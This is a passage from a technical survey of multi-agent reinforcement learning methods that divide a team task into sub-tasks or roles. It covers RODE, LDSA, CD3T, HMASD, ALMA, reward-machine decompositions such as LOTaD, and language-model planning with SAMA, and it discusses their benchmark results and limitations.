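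Choosing goals would be harder for a team. If a goal specifies where every agent should stand on a flat map, three agents require six numbers, and the largest maze that DISCOVER solved had six dimensions. A single policy controlled all six dimensions in that maze, whereas each member of a team must act on its own observations.

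## Learning roles and sub-tasks while training on the whole task

While MASER and similar methods search for states worth reaching, other methods search for a division of labour. In these methods, the team trains on the target task from the first step, with no separate training stages. No one defines the sub-tasks by hand. Each sub-task is a value of an internal variable, such as a label from 1 to 4, that an agent picks as it plays and that determines which policy it follows.

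These methods address a problem with shared networks. Agents usually learn faster if they all train one network, but they then tend to behave alike, for example by all chasing the ball in simulated football. Giving each agent its own network allows more variety but slows learning in large teams. If agents share a network only with teammates on the same sub-task, a team of 27 marines might need four policies instead of 27.

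### RODE: grouping actions by their effects

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, argue that finding good roles from scratch is no easier than learning the task without them, because both require a search through the same huge space of joint behaviour. They therefore divide the actions first and let the roles follow from that division:

1. During the first 50,000 time steps, an encoder network learns to represent each action as a list of 20 numbers, called its vector.
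2. A standard clustering algorithm, *k*-means, groups actions with similar vectors. Each group becomes the set of actions allowed in one role, and the groups then stay fixed.
3. Every few steps (five on most maps), each agent picks a role.
4. Until the next choice, the agent can use only that role's actions.

The vectors reflect what the actions do. Two further networks receive an action's vector, the agent's observation and its teammates' actions, and predict what the agent will observe next and what reward the team will get. Training minimises, summed over the agents,

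(error in the predicted observation)² + 10 × (error in the predicted reward)².

Actions with similar consequences therefore end up with similar vectors.

A role's vector is the average of its actions' vectors. To choose a role, a network turns the agent's history of observations and actions into another vector, and the value of each role is

*Q*(role) = history vector · role vector,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The agent takes the role with the highest value, apart from some random exploration. Within the role, it scores single actions in the same way. Two mixing networks like QMIX's combine the agents' values into team values, one for roles and one for actions. Both learn by the usual value-based rule, which reduces the squared gap between the present estimate and the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows. For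 roles, the reward is the total until the next choice.

For example, on the StarCraft map corridor, six zealots face 24 weaker zerglings, and each zealot has 30 possible actions: 24 attacks, four moves, stopping and doing nothing. RODE finds three clear groups of actions: attacking, moving north or east (towards the enemy) and moving south or west (away). An agent that moves at random within the north-or-east role for five steps always gets five steps further in that general direction, but if it could move in all four directions, it would do so only once in 32 attempts on average. Restricting the actions therefore produces the extended movement that MEDoE's higher temperature did not produce in football.

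Wang and colleagues tested RODE on all 14 maps of the StarCraft benchmark SMAC, with eight runs per map. After 2 million steps, RODE's median win rate was at least 3 percentage points higher than those of five other methods on ten maps, including all nine that the benchmark classes as hard or super hard. On the five easy maps, it typically needed more experience than the other methods. Wang and colleagues also ran ablations on the three hardest maps to identify which part of the method mattered.

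| Version of RODE | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups based on effects, ordinary networks for choosing roles and actions | Close to the full method |
| Random groups of actions | No better than QMIX |
| Every role allows every action, ordinary networks | About the same as QMIX |

Choosing roles thus brought little benefit by itself, and neither did having fewer actions. The groups had to reflect the actions' effects.

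RODE's designers still supplied some knowledge. They set the number of roles to two for a single enemy, three for enemies of one type and five for mixed enemies. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *LDSA* that RODE's code also contains hand-written rules that keep the four movement actions available to some roles. When they removed these rules, RODE failed to learn good policies.

Grouping actions also limits what a role can be. In the two-dimensional football game that Fosong and colleagues used, attackers and defenders push themselves in the same four directions. Attack and defence differ in when and where the players push, so no grouping of the actions could separate the two drills.

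### LDSA: a vector for each sub-task

LDSA (learning dynamic subtask assignment) leaves every action available in every sub-task. It starts with *k* numbered sub-tasks that have no content, and an encoder network turns each number into a vector of 64 entries. Another network summarises each agent's history as a vector of the same length. At every time step, the agent picks sub-task *i* with probability

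exp(*h* · *x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h* · *x*ⱼ),

where *h* is the agent's history vector and *x*ᵢ is the sub-task's vector. If the four products are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. The agent draws at random during training and takes the most probable sub-task afterwards. A decoder network generates the final layer of each sub-task's policy from the sub-task's vector, so a change in the vector changes the behaviour.

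The whole system trains together by minimising

*L* = *L*_TD − 0.001 × *D* + 0.001 × *S*.

*L*_TD is QMIX's ordinary loss. *D* is the sum of the squared distances between the sub-tasks' vectors, so subtracting it pushes the vectors apart. *S* is the KL divergence between an agent's choice probabilities at one step and the next, so penalizing it discourages constant switching.

Yang and colleagues ran LDSA five times on each of the 14 SMAC maps. Averaged over the maps, its median win rate was about 7 percentage points above the best of QMIX, ROMA and a version of RODE without its hand-written rules. The lead was at least 15 points on three of the super hard maps, including corridor, while LDSA and QMIX did about equally well on easy maps. These results don't show whether LDSA beats the published version of RODE, which includes those rules.

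Several ablations on three maps tested where the gain came from. Enlarging QMIX to the same number of parameters did not help. Without *D* and *S*, LDSA did worse than QMIX, and *D* mattered more. Choosing sub-tasks at random caused the largest drop. This last test is harsh, because an agent that draws a new sub-task at every step keeps switching policies before it can finish what it was doing. It shows that choosing sensibly among the policies matters, but a fixed random assignment for each episode would have been a more informative comparison.

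The designer has to choose the number of sub-tasks. Yang and colleagues tried several values on the corridor map. Their method already beat QMIX with two sub-tasks and did better with four, but using more than four added little. They then used four on every map.

### CD3T: action groups from a diffusion model

*Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CD3T. Like RODE, CD3T learns a vector for each action over the first 50,000 steps, groups the vectors with *k*-means and then fixes the groups. Agents choose a sub-task every five steps by RODE's rule, taking the one whose vector has the highest product with their history vector.

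The main change is in how the vectors are learned. CD3T keeps RODE's two prediction errors and adds a diffusion model. The method adds noise to an action's vector, and the model has to work out what noise it added, given the agent's observation and its teammates' actions. The loss is

*L* = *L*_prediction + 0.1 × ‖ε − ε̂‖²,

where ε is the noise that the method added and ε̂ is the model's estimate. Zhu and colleagues expect this model to represent complicated relationships between actions and situations better than RODE's simple network. CD3T also replaces QMIX's mixing network with one that uses the sub-task and action vectors to decide how much weight each agent's value gets.

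Zhu and colleagues tested CD3T with five seeds on eight SMAC maps, three SMACv2 maps, and two tasks in which agents forage for food on a grid. CD3T had the highest or nearly the highest win rate on all the SMAC maps, with the clearest advantage on the super hard ones. Its lead was slight in foraging, and on two of the SMACv2 maps another sub-task method, DT2GS, came close. A third method, ACORM, normally regroups its roles at every time step. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues limited it to one regrouping, as in CD3T, and its performance collapsed on nearly all the SMAC maps.

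In the ablation study, replacing the diffusion model with a simple network gave the lowest win rates on all three maps, and restoring QMIX's mixing network also reduced performance. These results show that the vectors matter, but no ablation grouped actions at random or let every sub-task use every action, so it is unclear whether the sub-tasks also help. On corridor, CD3T appears to find the same three groups as RODE, so any advantage over RODE there probably comes from the other uses of the vectors, such as scoring actions.

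A person sets the number of sub-tasks here too. The paper lists three as its setting, although win rates rose in its own test as the number increased from three to five.

| Method | Number of sub-tasks | When their definition is fixed | How often agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RODE | 2, 3 or 5, set according to the enemies | After 50,000 steps | Every 5 steps on most maps |
| LDSA | 4, set after trials on one map | Never; it changes throughout training | Every step |
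| CD3T | 3, set by hand | After 50,000 steps | Every 5 steps |

### ROMA and skill discovery

In ROMA, an earlier method from 2020, a network computes a role from each agent's local observation and feeds it into the agent's policy, rather than assigning the agent a sub-task from a list. An extra training objective encourages agents to specialise. ROMA has done poorly in later comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' LDSA experiments, it did worse than QMIX on most SMAC maps.

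Skill discovery starts from a different idea: behaviours are worth learning if an observer can tell them apart. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery*, apply it to a team and its members at the same time. Their method, HMASD, has a high-level policy that picks a skill for the whole team at regular intervals and then gives each agent an individual skill. It assigns these one after another, taking the earlier choices into account, so that two agents don't needlessly do the same thing. The low-level policy of agent *i* then learns from the reward

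λₑ × (team reward) + λ_D × ln *q*(team skill | state) + λ_d × ln *q*(skill of *i* | observation of *i*, team skill).

The λs are weights, and each *q* is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to the correct skill. With four equally likely skills, a discriminator that does no better than chance gives the correct one a probability of 25 per cent, and the logarithm is −1.39. If the agent behaves so distinctively that the probability rises to 90 per cent, the logarithm rises to −0.11. The agents can learn from these terms before the team has earned any reward.

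Yang and colleagues tested HMASD on three small StarCraft maps with a reward only for winning, and on three Overcooked kitchens, with five runs each. HMASD clearly beat MAPPO, MASER and the transformer-based method MAT on both benchmarks. On the StarCraft maps, MAPPO and MAT learned nothing, and MASER learned only the three-against-three marine battle. Without the discriminators' rewards, HMASD failed in most of the tests. Removing either the team skills or the individual skills also reduced performance.

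In HMASD, the designer chooses the number of skills of each kind, and many of them may not help with the task. On StarCraft's large maps, most of the learned skills took agents to areas without enemies, which made the skills easy to tell apart but useless for winning. HMASD also needs all the agents' observations each time it assigns skills, even after training, so its agents can act independently only between assignments.

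*Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (2024) presents a later method that learns skills from recorded play. It first learns codes for the behaviour of single agents, then combines them into codes for groups of varying size. Its group skills come closest to what a sub-team learns in a curriculum.

### Do the learned sub-tasks mean anything elsewhere?

People can name some of these sub-tasks after watching the team play. The clearest example is a small game from the HMASD experiments. Two agents must collect two diamonds, and one agent has to stand on a button while the other takes the diamond of the same colour. HMASD learned a team skill for each diamond and an individual skill for going to each button and each diamond. However, the designers had allowed exactly two team skills and four individual skills, which matches the structure of the game.

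The names fit less well when nobody knows the right number of sub-tasks. In one battle on the corridor map, LDSA used one of its four sub-tasks for agents that had already died. Two others both meant concentrating fire on an enemy, one for healthy agents and the other for weakened ones, so the four sub-tasks were not four separate jobs. A human designer would not create a training task for dead agents, but giving them their own sub-task may still help learning because it keeps their experience from interfering with the other policies.

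RODE provides the best evidence of reuse. Wang and colleagues put the policies trained on corridor into larger battles between the same types of unit. More enemies mean more attack actions, so they first collected some experience in each new battle and added each new action to the roles that contained old actions with similar effects. Without further policy training, a team three times as large still won half its battles. These policies transferred far better than the formation policies of Marzi and colleagues, which failed when the team grew from three agents to five, although a larger battle may change each agent's job less than a larger formation does. The experiment transferred the complete set of roles, so it doesn't show that a single role would be useful by itself.

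None of the three main methods, RODE, LDSA and CD3T, produces a sub-task that a smaller group of agents could train on alone. They don't supply the starting states or the reward that separate training would need. In their formal definitions, a sub-task has the same states, transition function and reward as the target task, and differs only in which agents belong to it and, for RODE and CD3T, which actions they may use. If the zealots in RODE's attack role on the corridor map trained separately, they could strike but could hardly approach the enemy, and their reward would still depend on the whole battle.

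HMASD's discriminators give the skills their own reward, so in principle an agent could practise them before attempting the task. But performance dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the team reward from the low-level training, because skills that were merely distinct were much less useful than skills shaped by the target task.

*Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (2019) suggests the opposite order for future work. The low-level policies would first train alone in a single-agent version of the task, and the team would then sort the resulting behaviour into skills. The automatic division of labour would therefore build on staged training.

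The StarCraft results for RODE, LDSA and CD3T are also little evidence of how these methods perform with sparse rewards, the setting where a curriculum is most needed. All three used SMAC's default reward, which gives points for damage. Without any reward, RODE could still group actions by what agents observe, but its role selector would have nothing to learn from. LDSA's sub-tasks would be trained only to differ from one another.

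### ALMA: who should do what

Even when the sub-tasks are known, the team still has to decide which agents work on each one. *ALMA* (Iqbal, Costales and Sha, 2022) studies tasks that contain several separate sub-tasks at once, such as putting out fires in different buildings. The designer states which objects belong to each sub-task and gives each its own reward. Methods based on reward machines, which describe a task by the events that must occur and their order, also assign agents to sub-tasks that the designer has specified.

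With *n* agents and *m* sub-tasks there are *m* to the power *n* possible assignments, so eight agents and three enemy armies allow 6,561. ALMA uses a proposal network to generate 32 complete assignments instead of scoring them all. The network assigns the agents one at a time, taking earlier assignments into account. A value network estimates the return from each complete assignment, and the team adopts the one with the highest estimate. The proposal network then learns to make that assignment more probable, with an entropy bonus. The process repeats every three or five steps, depending on the environment.

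Meanwhile, each group learns its own job with a QMIX-style method, using the reward for that job. Its agents see only their own group and the objects in that job. Hiding the rest is valid only if the jobs don't affect one another, at least when every group plays well.

The experiments used two environments:

- **SaveTheCity.** Two to five agents put out fires and repair buildings, and there is always one more building than there are agents. Some agents are better at fighting fires, some at repairs, and some mainly help others. There were eight runs.
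- **StarCraft with several armies.** Three to eight agents defend a base against two or three armies. There were five runs in each of four settings.

ALMA beat the other methods in SaveTheCity and in three of the four StarCraft settings. Its advantage was largest in the hardest setting, where stalkers and zealots fought with one fewer unit than the enemy and the next best methods won about 20 per cent of the time. Letting agents see the whole environment reduced performance significantly.

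Hand-written assignment rules were a strong alternative to ALMA. In SaveTheCity, agents learned faster at first when a rule sent each one to the nearest building where it was most useful, but their final success rate was lower. In StarCraft, the better of two such rules sometimes came close to ALMA, but the better rule varied between settings. Even with a good division into sub-tasks, the team therefore also had to learn how to spread its agents across them.

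### Does joint training beat training in stages?

Iqbal and colleagues also tested whether ALMA's two parts have to learn together. They took action policies trained with a hand-written assignment rule and, without further training, combined them with the assignment controller that ALMA had learned alongside its own policies. In the hardest StarCraft setting, the learned controller made these policies about four times as successful as they had been under the hand-written rule. The full ALMA system, whose parts had trained together, did better still.

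This test left out the fine-tuning that ends a sub-task curriculum. Like the replacement test in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, it shows only how the parts perform right after they are merged, so it is not strong evidence against staged training. The fourfold improvement is, if anything, encouraging for curricula, because it shows that parts from different training runs can work together immediately.

The action policies had also trained in the full task, with all the armies present, rather than in separate drills. Only the assignment rule was different. The experiment therefore compares policies that learned under the assignments they later had to carry out with policies that learned under other assignments. In one episode the paper describes, ALMA sent most of the team against one army and left a single zealot to hold off each of the other attackers. One of the hand-written rules instead tried to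 keep the fight against every army evenly matched, and agents trained that way would have had little practice at defending alone.

This is a reason to choose a curriculum's sub-teams with care. If attackers always practise in pairs but one of them often has to attack alone in the match, fine-tuning has more to correct. It might help to vary the size and composition of the sub-teams during the drills, or to choose them after a first attempt at the full task has shown which groups tend to form.

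Showing that joint training is better than a curriculum would require training groups on single armies, merging them, fine-tuning the whole team and comparing the result with ALMA after the same total number of steps. A test of ALMA with the armies closer together suggests that training on single armies could transfer reasonably well. The team had trained only with the armies as far apart as possible, yet its success rate held steady, and even rose slightly, as the armies started closer together. It fell only when they were so close that agents fighting one army came under attack from another.

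Joint training also requires an expert. ALMA learns to assign agents to sub-tasks, but the designer still has to identify the sub-tasks, list the objects that belong to each and write a reward for each. Iqbal and colleagues leave automatic sub-task discovery to future work.

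## Splitting a task that is written as a state machine

A designer can describe the whole task precisely enough for a program to derive the sub-tasks, instead of specifying each sub-task, as in ALMA. One such description is a reward machine, a finite-state machine that sets out the required events and their order. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines for single agents in 2018, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

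### The Repairs task as a machine

Shah, Lauffer and colleagues use a task called Repairs as their example in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*. Three robots move on a 7-by-12 grid. Two of them, no matter which, must meet at headquarters, which then sends a signal to a red station and a yellow station. After the signal, the robots must visit both stations, in either order. Only one robot at a time can enter a hazard zone, but the robots don't know this in advance.

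A reward machine for this task consists of:

- a set of states, which are the stages of the task, and a starting state;
- a set of events, such as the signal or a visit to the red station;
- a transition function, which gives the next state from the present state and an event;
- an output function, which here gives a reward of 1 when the team completes the task and 0 otherwise.

If we ignore the record of who is at headquarters, the machine has five states: nothing done, signal sent, yellow visited, red visited and both visited. A visit to a station before the signal doesn't change the state. A separate labelling function detects the events, for example by outputting "red" when a robot is in the red station.

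The machine also serves as a memory. Each robot observes only its own position, and in the same cell it may need to head for headquarters early in the episode and for a station later. Adding the machine's state to its observation lets it distinguish the two cases. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which the 2018 paper also introduced, learns separate Q-values for each machine state and updates all of them after every step, by working out what the reward and next machine state would have been in each case. A robot that enters the red station too early therefore still learns how to get there after the signal.

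However, giving every robot the whole state machine does not solve credit assignment, because a robot that does nothing while the others work still gets the full reward.

### Projection and validity

In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) split the team's machine into one for each agent. The designer gives each agent a local event set, made up of the events that matter to its job. An algorithm then merges any two states linked by an event outside that set, because the agent can't tell them apart. It merges more states where necessary so that each event still leads to only one next state. The result is called a projection of the team's machine.

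In Repairs, suppose robots 1 and 2 meet at headquarters, robot 2 then visits the yellow station and robot 3 visits the red one. Leaving out the events at headquarters, the projections look like this:

| State of the team's machine | Robot 1 (signal) | Robot 2 (signal, yellow) | Robot 3 (signal, red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Wait for signal | Wait for signal | Wait for signal |
| Signal sent | Finished | Visit yellow | Visit red |
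| Yellow visited | Finished | Finished | Visit red |
| Red visited | Finished | Visit yellow | Finished |
| Both visited | Finished | Finished | Finished |

Robot 3's machine has only three states, since it doesn't matter to robot 3 whether anyone has visited the yellow station. Each projection has its own reward and end, so an agent can practise it alone. Agents can't do this with the sub-tasks that RODE or LDSA learn.

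Some choices of event sets fail. If robot 3's set contained only the red event, the robot could visit the red station before the signal and count as finished. All the robots could then complete their sub-tasks while the team still needed a visit to the red station.

Neary and colleagues test for such mistakes by recombining the projections into one machine that covers every order in which their events could occur. The division is valid if this machine is bisimilar to the original, meaning that each can match every transition and reward of the other. In a valid division, a sequence of events completes the team's task if and only if each agent's part of the sequence completes that agent's sub-task. A program can check for bisimilarity, and if the check fails, the designer can add events to the agents' sets and try again.

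Validity also puts limits on the team's success rate *V*. If agent *i* completes its sub-task with probability *V*ᵢ, then

max(0, *V*₁ + … + *V*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *V* ≤ min(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ).

Three agents that each succeed 95 per cent of the time form a team that succeeds between 85 and 95 per cent of the time. With ten such agents, the lower limit falls to 50 per cent. Each agent's success rate here is measured with the whole team acting together, so a high score in solo practice doesn't guarantee it.

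### Training each agent alone

Neary and colleagues train every agent alone and then put the team together without fine-tuning. When an agent needs a shared event, such as the signal, the simulator generates that event with probability 0.3 at each opportunity. An agent that only has to wait for the signal therefore gets it after about three steps on average, however long real teammates would take to reach headquarters.

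Neary and colleagues tested their method on 10 by 10 grids, with 10 runs per task. In the rendezvous task, all agents must meet in one place before going to separate goals. With two agents, the method learned more than ten times faster than a centralised learner that controlled both, although a hierarchical method did slightly better. With ten agents, only their method learned the task in the time allowed. In a task where three agents press buttons to open each other's paths, their method's final policy took 20 fewer steps than the hierarchical method's.

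The learning curves count one step by every agent as a single step, even though each agent practises in its own copy of the environment. Fosong and colleagues instead add up the steps spent on every sub-task, and by that count ten agents practising alone would use ten steps for each one plotted. With two agents, the advantage over the centralised learner would still be more than fivefold. The comparison with ten agents is less clear, because the other methods might have learned if given ten times as many steps.

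Skipping fine-tuning is reasonable only if the agents affect each other solely through the events in the state machine. This is a strong assumption because it rules out, for example, agents colliding or blocking a corridor.

### Valid on paper, impossible on the grid

The hazard zone in Repairs breaks that assumption. Suppose robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one, and robot 3 gets there first. Robot 3 has finished its sub-task and has no reason to leave the zone, so robot 2 can't get in. The team fails even though the division is valid, and the validity test can't detect the problem because the state machine contains no map.

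Other valid divisions are merely slow. Robot 2 could help at headquarters and then visit both stations alone, but the team would finish sooner if robots 1 and 3 met at headquarters, robot 2 visited the yellow station and left the zone, and robot 3 then visited the red station. Identifying the faster division requires knowing where the robots start and where the stations are.

The opposite error is also possible. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) describe a sensible division that fails the validity test. One agent must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and the other must go through the door and start a generator. Starting the generator before the pipe is closed ruins the task. If the events happen in the order "door, generator, pipe", both agents complete their sub-tasks but the team fails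 its task, so the division is invalid.

That order can't happen on the actual map, because the way to the door is a one-way ramp and an agent that unlocks the door first can never return to the pipe. Corazza and colleagues let an expert write down such facts as a second state machine, and their relaxed test ignores any sequence of events that these facts rule out. The division then passes the test, and the same limits on the team's success rate still apply. The same facts can also be used to end a practice episode early once the agent can no longer earn a reward. Over 50 runs, training the agents separately took about a tenth as many steps as training a centralised controller. However, the expert has to know more about the environment, and a false "fact" could make the test accept a bad division.

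### From fixed rules to learning which division works

In Neary and colleagues' method, a person picks the event sets. Even small tasks offer many choices. With two agents and four buttons, each button's event can go to the first agent, the second or both, which gives 81 divisions before any test of validity. Smith, Neary and Topcu automated the choice in 2023 with a method called ATAD. It finds the valid divisions and scores each one before training by three rules:

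- each agent should have few events;
- the agents' sets should be about the same size;
- events should go to the agents for which they are most useful, according to numbers that a person may supply.

The person can also require an event to be in a particular agent's set, or forbid it.

Without the optional numbers, these rules give the same score to two divisions that differ only in which robot does what. If robots 2 and 3 swap stations, their sets stay the same size and the score doesn't change, even if robot 3 starts much closer to the red station. Many divisions can therefore tie for the best score.

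LOTaD (Learning Optimal Task Decompositions), the method that Shah and colleagues propose, uses ATAD's rules only to make a shortlist and chooses from it during training:

1. Before training, it lists the *k* valid divisions with the highest scores. In the main experiments *k* is 10.
2. At the start of each episode, it picks one division and gives each agent its sub-task.
3. All the agents train together with PPO and share one network. The inputs are the agent's own observation, a code for the chosen division, the state of the agent's sub-task and the state of the overall task.
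4. Each agent is rewarded mainly for completing its sub-task, with a small extra reward if the team completes the whole task. Faster completion earns more.
5. LOTaD updates a running value for each sub-task and uses these values to pick the next division.

After *H* further episodes with a division, the running value of each of its sub-tasks is

*V* = Σ α^(*H* − *h*) × *r*ₕ,

where *r*ₕ is the agent's reward in episode *h*, and α sets how quickly old rewards lose their influence. This matters because a sub-task that the agents failed early on may have become easy. However, the paper lists α as 1 in every experiment. In the printed formula, that would simply add up all past rewards at full weight, so the code may define α differently.

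The value of a division is the average over its sub-tasks. Always picking the highest value would be a mistake, because a good division can look bad until the agents have practised it. LOTaD therefore uses an upper confidence bound, a standard rule for bandits, which adds a bonus for divisions it has seldom tried. In its usual form the score is

value + β × √(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of episodes so far, *n* is the number with this division, and β controls the size of the bonus. The following numbers are invented, except that β is 0.5, as in the experiments. After 100 episodes, one division has a value of 0.6 from 60 tries, and another has a value of 0.4 from five tries. Their scores are 0.74 and 0.88, so the rule picks the second. If its value stays at 0.4, its bonus will shrink with further tries and the first will soon be ahead again.

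### What LOTaD achieved

Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with two baselines. ATAD picks one division before training, breaking ties arbitrarily, and Monolithic gives every agent the whole task. There were five seeds per method and five environments:

- **Repairs**, with three robots.
- **Cooperative Buttons**, the three-agent button task from Neary and colleagues.
- **Four-Buttons**, in which two agents press four buttons, with yellow before red.
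- **Cramped-Corridor**, an Overcooked kitchen where the agents can block each other's way to the pot.
- **Asymmetric-Advantages**, an Overcooked kitchen where the agents are in separate rooms, each better placed for different jobs.

LOTaD earned a higher reward than both baselines in all five, and Monolithic consistently earned the lowest. LOTaD searches within a single training run, so its learning curves include the training used for the search. ATAD's results varied more between runs, as expected of a method that relies on luck to pick the best division. The plots slightly favour LOTaD because they show the reward of whichever of its ten divisions is currently best, and the highest of ten noisy results tends to be a little too high.

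Dividing the task helped even in the kitchens, where the agents must do the main steps in order. For instance, while one agent fills the pot with onions, the other, whose job is to plate and deliver the soup, can fetch a plate and wait by the pot.

When the researchers removed the state of the overall task from the network's inputs, the team was largely unable to complete Repairs, and it learned more slowly and less reliably in Cramped-Corridor. Removing it made no significant difference in the other three environments, where the agents don't get in each other's way. These results fit the explanation of the hazard zone, in which a robot that has finished its own job can learn to leave the zone only if it knows that the team still needs something there. The drawback of including this state is that all the agents must be informed of events anywhere in the environment, even after training.

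Shah and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist in Four-Buttons, using 10 seeds. Both very short and very long lists made learning harder. A short list may contain no good division, and LOTaD can't add one to the list. A long list takes more episodes to explore. They caution that chance and the choice of β may have affected this comparison, which covered only one task.

### A curriculum that nobody planned

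Shah and colleagues remark that trying many divisions of the task acts as a natural curriculum. For example, Robot 1 may at first only have to help at headquarters, and later get the longer job of going there and then to the red station.

This differs from hand-designed curricula in two ways. First, the full team is always present and always attempts the whole task. Robot 1's job is easy only because its teammates do the rest, so an easier sub-task for one agent may mean a harder one for another. Second, nobody orders the sub-tasks by difficulty. The selection rule favours divisions whose sub-tasks the agents often complete, which may put easy sub-tasks first, but its bonus also favours divisions the agents have rarely tried.

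The remark is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare the shared network with separate networks for each division, or compare LOTaD with a team that trained on the best division from the start. If practice on other divisions helps, LOTaD should sometimes learn faster than that team, even though it uses some episodes on worse divisions.

### Larger groups and many tasks

LOTaD gives each sub-task to a single agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (Zheng and Yu, 2024) instead divides a task into a hierarchy of simpler sub-tasks and assigns them to small groups of agents, which is closer to the sub-teams of a curriculum. The method allows for agents that depend heavily on each other and for events that happen at the same time. In three environments, it outperformed other methods that had the same knowledge of events.

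A team trained with LOTaD also has to be trained again from scratch when the task changes. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of policies for many tasks. In each training episode, every agent receives a randomly drawn task written as a state machine, such as "reach token 6 and then token 8", and the team succeeds only if all the agents complete their tasks. Each agent knows its teammates' tasks, so it can learn to help them, for example by holding a door open.

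To make this work, the method gives each agent a bonus for finishing its own task, in a form that leaves the best team policy unchanged. It also uses a network trained beforehand to turn each state machine into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar tasks. Without this network, teams of four could end up with worse policies. After training, the agents' value estimates can be used to decide which agent should get which task. The method does not split a team's task, so someone still has to provide the separate tasks and the labelling function.

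### Learning the machine itself

All these methods start from a machine that describes the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues generate the team's machine automatically in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their program needs a simplified model of the environment and a description of the desired behaviour in a formal logic. Agents learned about as fast with the generated machines as with hand-made ones, or faster. Generating the machine may prevent mistakes in writing it, but the user has to write two formal descriptions instead of one.

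A team could also learn the machine from experience. In *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo, 2023), each agent learns its own machine while it learns to act. The agent records the events in each episode, and a program called ILASP searches for the smallest machine that reaches its final state on the successful records but not on the unsuccessful ones. The opening parts of a successful record also serve as examples of failure, because the episode would have ended sooner if any of them had been enough.

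Each agent's machine starts with two unconnected states, a start and an end. If no machine of the current size fits, the program adds a state and tries again. Whenever the machine changes, the agent discards its Q-values and relearns them, since they depend on the machine's structure.

Ardon and colleagues tested this in two tasks on 7 by 7 grids, with five seeds. In the three-agent button task, agents with learned machines reached the maximum reward with much less training than agents without machines, though the agents without machines eventually found a shorter solution. In the two-agent rendezvous task, the agents failed without machines and succeeded with learned ones. One learned machine lacked the transition for stepping off a button. The team managed without this transition, which the shortest route to the goal never uses.

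Learning a single machine for the whole team failed in both tasks. In the button task, ILASP did not find a machine within an hour. Finding the smallest machine that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, and a team's machine has more states and more events than any one agent's. In the rendezvous task, the team did not succeed once in a million steps, so there was no successful record to learn from. Similarly, MASER can't choose sensible subgoals until the team has earned some reward.

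Learning a separate machine for each agent avoids both problems, but only because someone has already divided the task. Each agent trains alone, with simulated signals from its partners, and the environment signals when its part is done. Ardon and colleagues list this division and the labelling functions among their method's assumptions. LOTaD finds the division itself but must be given the team's machine. A method that found both the division and the machines would have to learn the team's machine first, which is the step that failed.

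Work on single agents may make that step easier. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine, and learn the machines through a curriculum. This can work where learning a single equivalent machine is not feasible, and Ardon and colleagues suggest it as a next step for teams. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports a faster way to fit machines to records. On a 5 by 5 grid with a five-stage task, the method found the right machine in 56 seconds, while two earlier methods ran out of time. Faster fitting would help with the button task but not with the rendezvous task, where there was nothing to fit.

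*FORM* (2025) learns state machines written in a more expressive logic and assigns a separate learning agent to each state. The agents that helped earn the final reward split it equally. They take over from one another, like the policies in Cooperative Soft Actor Critic, rather than acting at the same time as a team of robots would.

The labelling function is harder to do without, because it determines which events a machine can contain. If nobody has defined "door opened" as an event, none of these methods can make it a step in the task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement for a single agent. The paper infers the machine from the agent's policy and the states it passes through, without labels or rewards, and demonstrates the method on small grids. But the policy must already reflect the task, and a team that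 has never completed its task has no such policy.

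## Using language models to divide the task

A team that has never completed its task has no successful episodes from which to infer a state machine or choose subgoals. A language model may still propose useful sub-tasks, because its training text covers many similar tasks. For example, given a description of the room with the crate, it could suggest opening the door as a sub-task even if no agent has opened it yet. cMALC-D and the video-based teacher of Pantè and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to pick variants of the whole task. A language model can also name the steps within a task, assign each one to an agent, or write the rewards for practising them.

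### SAMA: a language model plans and trained agents act

In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan and reinforcement learning to train agents to carry out the plan. They argue that methods that learn subgoals from scratch tend to produce many that have little to do with the reward. People skip most of these subgoals because of what they already know, for example that a cook prepares ingredients before cooking them.

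Their method, SAMA, begins with some preparation:

1. The language model reads the source files of published papers about the game, paragraph by paragraph, and condenses the relevant ones into a manual.
2. It uses the game's code to translate states into sentences, such as "Both crafting tables are making onion soups".
3. It invents a varied set of game states and writes subgoals for the agents in each.
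4. For each kind of subgoal, it writes a short Python function that returns 1 if the agent has reached the subgoal and 0 otherwise. This number is the agent's reward.
5. MAPPO trains a policy whose inputs are the agent's observation, the manual and a written subgoal.

Inventing the practice subgoals in advance avoids the cost of querying the language model throughout training.

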